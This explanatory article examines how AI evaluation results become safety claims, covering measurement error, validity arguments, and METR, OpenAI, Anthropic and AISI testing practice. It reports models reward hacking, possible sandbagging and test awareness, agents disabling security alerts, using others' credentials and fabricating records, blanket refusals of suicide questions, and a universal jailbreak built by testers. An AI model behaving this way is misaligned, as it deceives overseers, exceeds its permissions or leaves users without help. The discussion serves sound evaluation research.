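# Safety claims from AI evaluations: measurement instruments, data pipelines and human interpretation

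## How a test run becomes a claim about safety

An evaluation of an AI system is a test of what the system can do or how it behaves. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind evaluate their most capable models, often called frontier models, before releasing them. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent groups such as METR, a Californian non-profit, test many of the same models. Much of this work examines whether a model is dangerous, for example whether it could break into computer networks, help an amateur make a biological weapon, or do enough AI research to speed up the development of its successors. A developer uses the results to make a safety claim, which is a statement that the model lacks a dangerous ability, behaves acceptably, or has adequate safeguards around it.

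Such claims took on formal weight in 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company described thresholds of dangerous capability at which it would add safeguards or hold back, and committed to testing its models against them. A test result could now directly affect whether a company trained a model further or released it.

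There are about ten steps between the question and the published claim, and at each one people assume something that the test does not check. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, is a good example, partly because METR ultimately declined to endorse a figure.

### From the question to the transcript

The test was meant to find how long a software task Sol could complete on its own. METR expresses the answer as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes on half its attempts. Long software tasks matter for safety because a model that can complete them might also automate AI research, which is much harder to test directly. Most safety tests rely on a stand-in of this kind. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of biological weapons. The concern is that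 a model could help a non-expert make one. Evaluators would look for whether the model supplies technically sound protocols, but the result they record may be a score on a set of biology questions. Evaluators call a property they want to learn about but cannot observe directly a construct. Each link between the construct and the score is an assumption, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes many safety scores as resting on "proxy chains whose validity is assumed rather than justified".

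METR's task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone who relies on it assumes that the tasks resemble the work in question and that a competent agent could pass each of them. Broken tasks are common enough to make the second assumption risky. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a fault in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work. The instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the automatic check looked in one particular place, so an agent could do the work and still fail. When a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, Anthropic's engineers first suspect that the task is broken. Suites also go out of date. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on newer models.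 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which it works on a task. METR used a ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Each run also has a budget, which limits the tokens (word fragments), attempts, time and money the system may use. To treat the score as the model's ability, an evaluator must assume that this harness and budget brought out the model's best performance. Trying to bring out that performance is called elicitation, and it can make a large difference. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better on simulated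 network attacks when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session and so kept the relevant details available. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) writes a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the harness and j the grader. A leaderboard holds c and j fixed, and its readers then take the score as a property of m alone.

METR accessed Sol through an API, a connection over which it sent text and received replies. OpenAI supplied the final model and a version it labelled "railfree". The serving stack is the hardware and software that run a model and return its output. An outside tester in this position takes it on trust that the stack delivers what a customer would get, with no truncated replies, unannounced version changes or numerical faults.

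The model's commands run in a test environment, which is the machine, files, network and services it acts on. The evaluator assumes that this environment works and resembles the real setting in the respects that matter. Sometimes evaluators depart from the real setting on purpose. To measure the underlying ability of OpenAI models in cyber tests, AISI left internet access on and disabled the classifiers that normally screen for cyber misuse. OpenAI later noted that such conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment.

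A transcript records what the model read, wrote and did in a run. METR also received Sol's raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers or acts. A transcript may be incomplete or untruthful, although anyone who judges a run from it assumes otherwise. For example, an agent can finish by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, guards against this with three separate records of each run: a trace of the agent's actions, logs from the services it called, and a snapshot of the environment afterwards.

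### From the transcript to the claim

A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each run succeeded. The test of Sol broke down at this step because METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated on its ReAct harness. This kind of cheating, often called reward hacking, means scoring well through a shortcut in the task or grader instead of doing the intended work. METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure. This is reasonable, but it understates a model's ability if the model could have done the task without cheating.

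The evaluator next averages over runs, which can hide how much an attacker would gain by retrying. Two models might both score 30%, one by solving the same 30% of tasks every time and the other by having a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With ten attempts at each task, an attacker would solve about 97% of them using the second model (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), but still only 30% using the first.

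METR then fits a statistical model, a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people need for each task, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for the AI model. There is some reason to doubt human ratings of difficulty in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with the question writers' difficulty labels and found only a weak relationship. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) leaves open whether models and people find different questions hard or whether the labels were poor.

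Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. According to the trade magazine R&D World, METR calculated it three ways. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well outside the range in which the suite gives reliable values. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

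Finally, someone compares the evidence with a danger threshold and writes down the verdict. Thresholds usually describe an ability in prose, so people must decide which results would demonstrate it. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated Sol as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judged that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement. To check a judgement like the one about self-improvement, a reader can start by asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match, as Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) recommends to policymakers.

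### Readings and results

Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for the steps in a chain like this one. A reading, or "indication", is the final state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire. A measurement result, or "outcome", is a claim about the object, usually with a unit and an uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of an object whose mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. In *The Epistemology of Measurement*, a dissertation built on case studies with NIST, Tal (2012) argued that a result can be reached from a reading only by inference. On his account, to measure a quantity is to estimate a parameter in an idealised model of the measuring process, and the estimate depends on theoretical and statistical assumptions. For example, a measuring rod lengthens when it is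 warm, so a careful user corrects the reading with an equation for thermal expansion, which adds its own uncertainty.

In an AI evaluation, the recorded passes and failures are readings. "Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours" is a result inferred from them. "Sol does not reach High in AI self-improvement" is a further claim that also depends on where OpenAI set the threshold for High. Philosophers of measurement stress that the same readings can support different results if people model the measurement process differently. For example, when METR treated a shortcut in three different ways, the same set of runs gave time horizons that differed by a factor of more than twenty.

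One way to check whether a result reflects the model or the instrument is to see whether different instruments agree. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reports such a check on eight language models, with five instruments for measuring their preferences among 15 outcomes. Of the preference signal specific to a model, 87.6% depended on which instrument the researchers used. The same check can be applied to coding tests, but the percentage should not be carried over to them, because preferences are probably harder to measure consistently than the ability to repair software.

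Metrology, the science of measurement, has come late to AI evaluation. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens the field to a "wild-west" of practices whose results nobody can compare, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes a general lack of standardisation, repeatability and precision. Standards bodies have started to respond. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced draft guidance for public comment and called automated benchmarks a "common measurement instrument".

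### What the margin of error covers

A small example shows how much can go wrong between reading and result. Suppose that a model attempts 200 tasks once each and solves 60, a score of 30%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, which estimates how far a score typically strays from its long-run value because of chance:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/200) ≈ 0.032

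The standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.4 points, to either side of the estimate, so it runs from 23.6% to 36.4%.

The formula treats the tasks as independent random draws from a much larger population of similar tasks. NIST calls the success rate over that population generalized accuracy, and the success rate on the fixed set benchmark accuracy. The interval is too wide for a claim about these 200 tasks alone, because it allows for chance in which tasks were chosen. It can be too narrow for a claim about the population if the tasks come in related groups. When Miller accounted for such grouping in DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

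The interval of ±6.4 points covers only random error, which varies from one sample of tasks to the next. Random error shrinks as tasks are added, and using 800 tasks instead of 200 would halve the interval. Systematic error pushes results in the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it. The interval leaves out at least four systematic errors. The sizes given for them below are invented to show how each might affect the score of 30%.

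| Source of error | Supposed fault | Success rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Biased tasks | The model solves 57 of 150 short tasks and 3 of 50 long ones, but the dangerous work is half short and half long | 22% |
| Weak harness | With better tools the model would solve 30 more tasks | 45% |
| Grader error | The grader rejects one genuine success in five | 37.5% |
| Faulty machines | 20 runs crash at random and count as failures | 33.3% |

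Only the last of these rates lies inside the interval. Faults can also add up. If the grader rejects one success in five and 20 runs crash, the model actually succeeded in 75 of 180 working runs, or 41.7%. A developer with a danger threshold of 40% would then publish an interval entirely below the threshold for a model that is above it.

Evaluators can find and correct some of this. Crashes usually leave traces in the transcript, a second grader can recheck a sample, and anyone who knows the mix of real work can reweight the tasks to match it. A weak harness is harder to detect, because the runs don't show how the model would have done with a better one. A faulty harness can also make a newer model seem more improved than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that appeared to improve on a database test. It had begun adding LIMIT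 clauses, which cap the number of rows a query returns, and so avoided a defect in the harness. After an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

Researchers disagree about how far such errors undermine a safety claim. OpenAI argues in its playbook that a strong harness and visible checks for known faults can make test results usable evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Validity theorists argue that a score supports no conclusion until someone has stated and defended what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls a "sound inferential bridge" from the score to its interpretation. Sceptics maintain that even well-run tests cannot show on their own that a model is safe, because a dangerous behaviour can be absent from every test and still appear in use.

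## The view that careful testing gives usable evidence of safety

Defenders of testing accept that evaluations contain systematic errors which no confidence interval covers. They argue that most of these errors have known causes, that evaluators can look for them, and that a result is useful as long as it isn't applied beyond the conditions of the test. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) compares evaluation to laboratory biology. A biologist who finds that treated cells contain less of some protein runs another experiment to learn whether the cells are making less of it or breaking it down faster. Similarly, a model that spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed, and an evaluator who wants to know has to test that too.

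In its playbook of 29 May 2026, OpenAI turned this attitude into a procedure for outside evaluators. The evaluators decide what kind of claim they want to make, choose a setup that can support it, and check the runs for five known faults.

### Matching the setup to the claim

| Claim | Setup it requires | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do tasks of a given type | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, its cost, and why it is a credible stand-in for the claimed ability |
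| Controlled comparison: system A outperforms system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | Everything the systems shared, and its known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards withstand a given kind of attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question | The safeguards in place, the method of attack, and the effort allowed |

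Suppose two models attempt the same simulated network attacks through one simple harness, and model A completes 40% of them and model B 35%. These results can be used to compare the models because everything else was the same. They do not show that both models fall below a danger threshold of 50%, since B might complete 55% with tools better suited to it. But a table listing B's 55% beside A's 40% would not compare the models fairly, because nobody had tuned the tools for A. OpenAI asks evaluators to label such a table as a comparison of whole systems.

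OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good use of a fixed setup. METR applies the same tasks, scoring rules and curve-fitting method to every model in a batch, with a small set of reusable harnesses. When it expanded its task suite and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models. The resulting figures are good for comparing models, but any one of them may understate what a model could do. In AISI's tests on simulated attacks, performance was still rising at the largest budget it tried, and OpenAI would call such a score a lower bound.

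A test of safeguards needs a determined attacker. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that bypasses a model's safeguards on many requests. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the pattern and preserved it from turn to turn. The jailbreak elicited prohibited content across the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. If the testers had only typed in the requests, a good score would have shown little more than resistance to simple prompting.

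The opposite mistake is to give the attacker a far larger budget than real attackers have, which exaggerates the danger. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of each success where evaluators can measure it. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5, a success costs $250 on average. Many criminals could afford that, so the 2% success rate is less reassuring than it looks.

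### Checking for five known faults

Reward hacking and contamination make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and removing these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Contamination means that the tasks, their answers or close variants were in the model's training data, or that the model could find them during the test, for example by browsing the web. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

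Refusals and sandbagging have the opposite effect. A model that declines a hacking task gets the same mark as one that cannot do it, so OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many runs refusals affected. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, looked for it in GPT-5.5 by giving the model reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove the ability. GPT-5.5 still scored between 99.6% and 100%. However, in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. GPT-5.5 may have guessed that Apollo was testing its honesty, so the result is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

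Broken test problems can raise or lower a score. A capable model can fail because a file is missing or a requirement is unstated, and a weak model can pass by finding a hidden answer file or the correct fix in a code repository's history.

For safety, understating a dangerous ability is a worse error than overstating it. Overstating it leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but understating it may lead to the release of a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Refusals, sandbagging and unsolvable tasks can all make a test understate an ability, so they deserve the most attention when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous one. In a test of good behaviour, contamination is the more worrying fault, because a model may recognise the questions and give the approved answers.

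The GPT-5.4 evaluation is good evidence for the defenders of testing, because people found a large error by reading the runs and then corrected it. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation is less encouraging, because the same kind of check prevented a false claim but did not establish what the correct claim would be.

### Claims about misalignment

The playbook covers what models can do and whether safeguards hold. In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to act in ways its developer did not intend. A harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how the model misbehaves, so it is unclear which harness an evaluator should choose.

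OpenAI's later post *How we measure alignment* describes how the company combines three sources of evidence. Fixed tests track known failures, such as agents ignoring an explicit refusal of permission. Monitoring of real work can reveal other failures. In one case, an agent was told not to send Slack messages and switched off security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. OpenAI also gives AI "auditor" agents a large computing budget to alter tasks and environments in search of misbehaviour. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When the auditors expose a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI checks the finding and writes a new test for it.

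All three methods have weaknesses, and OpenAI lists many of them. Monitors can miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and newer models are better at noticing that a test environment is artificial. But one of OpenAI's findings suggests that fixed tests remain useful even when models recognise them as tests. Models that often reasoned about the test itself, which OpenAI calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated how often they would misbehave. Yet models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use. This evidence comes from OpenAI's own study of one kind of behaviour. It suggests that a reader could use the scores to compare models, but not to predict how often a model will ignore a warning.

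### Anthropic's recommendations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, also concerns behaviour. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from a test of specific capabilities. The user may want the harm, as when asking for instructions on self-harm, or may not intend any, as when asking about the right dose of a drug. The recommendations cover how to design, run and report such tests.

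Test design starts with a clearly defined question. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic separates observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which examine whether an intervention changed its behaviour. For example, an observational test might find that a new model assists with fewer scams than its predecessor. To show that new safety training caused the improvement, a developer would need to compare models that differ only in that training.

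Anthropic also wants technical researchers to work with experts in the relevant harm, such as psychologists or biologists, who can judge what a good response is. Their judgment often rules out the refusal rate as a measure of safety. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score well on refusals but fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance and needless refusal. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful requests and zero on the harmless ones, so an evaluator who used only the harmful requests would miss the needless refusals.

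Many harms emerge over several messages. In Anthropic's example, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent, but together they suggest a plan to target vulnerable people. A fixed script cannot react to the model's answers, so Anthropic has a second AI model play the user. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, which is much stricter than marking each response separately. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad response at each turn would fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). In practice, the chance of a bad response probably rises as the user pushes further.

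Anthropic recommends running tests in restricted environments with real-time monitoring, especially for cybersecurity. After incidents of its own, it had temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. However, evaluators cannot observe what a model would do with internet access if they don't give it any.

AI graders also need checking. Anthropic warns that they may favour long answers or models from their own developer, or pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. It advises developers to compare the graders' grades with those of human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document the setup so that others can reproduce the result.

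Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying for its grants, suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. With a failure rate of 5%, the standard-error formula gives a margin of roughly ±4.3 percentage points for 100 items and ±1.4 for 1,000. A 100-item test could therefore miss a real difference of a few points between two models. Anthropic also tells applicants to test the product in which the risk arises, because a test run through an API, for example, is a poor basis for a claim about a consumer chatbot. Since simulated users are imperfect, it asks researchers to compare them with real use where they can.

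### Is flawed testing better than none?

Some faults will remain even if evaluators follow all this advice. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, argues that policymakers should use evaluations anyway, because the usual alternative is to make policy with no evidence. He accepts much of the case against testing, including that developers "teach to the test", that later models may have seen the answers, and that nobody can say in general whether 90% is an excellent score or merely a good one. He thinks it is a mistake either to trust evaluations blindly or to ignore them. People who ignore them fall back on impressions, or on a default such as leaving the industry to regulate itself.

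A poor test can still be informative. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test flags 70% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. If the test flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 64% (0.14/0.22). If the model passes, the chance falls to about 8% (0.06/0.78). Either result could reasonably change what the regulator does next.

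The calculation requires knowing roughly how often the test errs. A regulator who treats a pass as proof of safety may drop precautions that a 20% risk had justified, and would then have been better off without the test. Manheim says that users of evaluations need to know what the evaluators did, what the result implies, and how to act on it within an established framework, because information that changes nobody's decision has no value. He considers all three requirements poorly met, though he sees slow progress on the last.

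Manheim's argument is a convincing reason to keep testing, but a test can be better than nothing and still not be good enough to justify releasing a model. The argument also depends on policymakers carrying on much as before if they had no test results. If they would hold back a model until someone had shown it to be safe, a weak test could do harm by giving them a reason to stop waiting. Manheim also concedes that better practice will not remove every difficulty. For example, auditors may need to keep test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it harder for the public to check the test.

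### Developers who test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in releasing their models, and they also write advice on testing, run many of the tests and decide what the results mean. Critics say that the companies are judging their own products. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded an institute called AVERI to press for outside audits for this reason. The Midas Project, a group that tracks company policies, adds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies also write the standards by which they are judged. It finds that safety commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a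 post on the forum LessWrong that predates the playbook, complains that companies report strong results on dangerous tasks but usually don't explain why these indicate safety.

The companies reply that outsiders already check their work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and that payment never depends on their findings. Some assessors run their own tests, and others review OpenAI's methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve. Outside reviewers spent several weeks on the method. OpenAI changed the retraining process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their advice. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests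 on each other's public models and published the results.

These arrangements still leave the developer with considerable control. OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' publications, which it says protects confidential information and ensures accuracy. But the contract excerpts it released require its written approval without limiting the reasons it can refuse. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers choosing their auditors at all, and proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment. METR's report on Sol shows that an outside group can publish findings that are awkward for OpenAI, but the public can't tell from it whether OpenAI has blocked other findings.

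Governments have begun to write their own guidance, which partly answers the complaint about standards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), is part of a series by a network of government evaluators that also includes the EU, France and Singapore. Developers have also offered outsiders closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like its own employees', and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomes such arrangements but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight.

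## The view that a score needs a stated validity argument

An outside auditor with full access to a company could rerun its safety tests, get the same scores, and still not know whether those scores support the company's claims about its model. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of measurement in psychology and education, have worked on this problem for decades because they also try to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. They define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score for a particular use. Some AI researchers and philosophers want developers to adopt the same standard: when reporting a score, they would also state the assumptions connecting it to the safety claim and give evidence for each.

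### Measurement plus assumptions

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka write the idea as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

F is the set of models tested, M(F) is their scores, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the inference, the conclusion someone wants to draw. The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The scores imply the conclusion only together with the assumptions, so a critic can accept every figure in a report and still reject its conclusion by showing that one assumption is false.

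Freiesleben and Zezulka take a procedure with four steps from educational testing:

1. State the intended inference, including the property it concerns and how far it reaches.
2. List the assumptions, or validity conditions, under which the scores would imply it.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

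A broad conclusion usually contains several smaller inferences, each with its own conditions. For example, researchers treated a low error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark that drove much of the progress in computer vision during the 2010s, as a sign that models were getting better at classifying images generally. This conclusion involves three inferences. The first is a generalization from the test images to others of the same kind, which requires a large random sample that is independent of the models. The second is an extrapolation to other image benchmarks, which requires the models to perform similarly on them. The third is what Freiesleben and Zezulka call a conceptualization, which requires the labels and scoring rule to capture what it means to classify an image well.

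The evidence for these conditions is mixed. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set in 2019, copying the original method of collecting images, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. The scoring rule also allowed five guesses, so a model could correctly label a miniature schnauzer, add "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", and still get full marks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to how often a model will misclassify images in general, but a good guide to which of two models is better. OpenAI's playbook similarly distinguishes comparing models from estimating what one of them can do.

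### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

The further a claim goes beyond the test, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook. A construct, such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness, is abstract, so the evaluator has to define it and choose indicators for it.

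If a model solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, we can reasonably infer that it would also do well on textbook questions, because both require many of the same techniques. The claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is much harder to support. Expert reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad problems reveal little about these.

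Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity to examine such claims. The table applies them to an invented case, in which an evaluator wants to infer from a model's score on short hacking exercises that the model could break into a company's network.

| Kind of validity | General question | Question about the hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover everything relevant to the claim? | Do they include moving between machines and avoiding detection? |
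| Criterion | Do the scores agree with a trusted measure, or predict later results? | Do models that solve more exercises get further in full simulated attacks? |
| Construct | Does the test capture all of the property and nothing else? | Do the scores reflect hacking skill, or memory of published solutions? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Would the model do as well against a network with active defenders? |
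| Consequential | What are the effects of using the score? | Would developers train for the exercises and neglect other risks? |

Two checks of construct validity have become useful in AI research. Convergent validity means that a test's results agree with those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity means that they differ from the results of tests of other properties.

Not every claim needs a full validity argument. The claim that a model solved 80% of these exercises is about a criterion, and a careful record of the runs is nearly enough to support it. Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding a test that fails to establish the broadest claim made from it, since it may support a narrower one. But some broad claims have legal effects. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and the classification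 brings extra duties for the developer. If the benchmarks do not track the risk, regulators may impose those duties on the developers of the wrong models.

### A refusal rate and users in crisis

Suppose a chatbot refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and its developer concludes that it is safe for users in crisis. The sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6 points around 99%. The conclusion is still wrong, and the four steps help locate the mistake.

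The developer first has to define "safe for users in crisis", a construct that could cover different users, products and harms. One workable definition is that when people tell the chatbot, openly or indirectly, about thoughts of suicide or self-harm, it nearly always gives a reply that a clinician would judge acceptable. This definition is much closer to a criterion because clinicians can rate replies.

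To get from the refusal rate to that claim, the developer needs at least four assumptions:

- Generalization: the 1,000 prompts are a fair sample of harmful prompts, and the model did not train on them.
- Extrapolation: the chatbot behaves the same way in long conversations, in role-play and in the app that people actually use.
- Conceptualization: a refusal is the safe reply, so more refusals mean more safety for these users.
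- Decision: releasing the chatbot on the strength of this score would leave users better off, including groups such as teenagers, and would have no harmful side effects.

The next step is to look for evidence. Private, newly written prompts would provide much of the support the generalization needs. The extrapolation is doubtful if, as in most safety benchmarks, each test consists of a single message. The conceptualization fails because a refusal can be a failure to help, as in Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Even when a user asks for something dangerous, such as a lethal dose, withholding the figure is only part of a good reply.

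Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 prompts seem to come from a person at risk, and that the chatbot refuses all 300. In 120 cases the refusal is a single sentence that expresses no concern and doesn't mention where to find help. A clinician might accept only the other 180 replies, or 60%. The refusal rate would still be 99%, because those 120 failures count as successes. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct the error, and training the model to refuse more readily could raise the score while making the chatbot worse for the people the claim is about. Anthropic's advice to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers would catch some of these failures, but neither count measures the quality of the reply.

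Real models show a related trade-off. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models and found that those that scored better on refusal benchmarks tended to score worse on over-refusal benchmarks, which check whether a model is too cautious. This finding does not show how such models treat people in crisis.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, by Cheng Yu and colleagues, includes a small test that gave chatbots mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. Some scenarios contained open disclosures, while others used hints, role-play or several turns. An AI model graded the replies on skills such as building trust and responding to the teenager's concerns. In scenarios about a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol fell below the threshold for a good reply 12.5% of the time. That figure is rough because the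 AI grader exactly matched an expert's judgment on only 77% of 30 sampled items. The researchers also did not observe any real teenagers, so they could not tell whether poor replies did harm.

In the last step, the developer narrows the claim to something like "the chatbot refused 99% of harmful requests sent as single messages". This narrower claim is still useful to anyone who wants to know whether the chatbot gives dangerous instructions. To claim more, the developer would need clinicians' ratings of whole conversations and, ideally, evidence of how users fared afterwards.

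### What two reviews of benchmarks found

Few benchmarks come with an argument this complete. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined 445 benchmarks for language models. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then excluded more by hand and recorded how each remaining paper defined its target, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

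The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as is common for terms like "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept (0.782 × 0.522 ≈ 0.41). Just over half, 53.4%, came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an essay by Bean, Hafner and colleagues in Transformer, attributes this partly to a change in what researchers want to measure. Methods did not keep up as benchmarks went, within a decade, from testing whether a program could recognise handwritten digits to testing "reasoning" and "harmlessness".

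These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and those benchmarks may be better or worse.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, asking which risks each one covers, how it quantifies them and how its scores relate to the real world. They coded the benchmarks manually and warn that their counts indicate trends rather than precise values. They found that 170 benchmarks, or 81%, test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Two look for unanticipated kinds of failure. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass or failure rate, so a rude remark could count as much as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks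 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In 68%, the model answers a single isolated message.

Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as having a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. A benchmark designer first replaces an abstract idea such as harmlessness with a set of prompts or scenarios, then replaces the model's behaviour with a number. In the crisis example, requests for dangerous information stand in for the many ways people express distress, and refusals stand in for good replies. A developer could measure refusals perfectly and still be misled by both substitutions.

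### Calibrating a safety test

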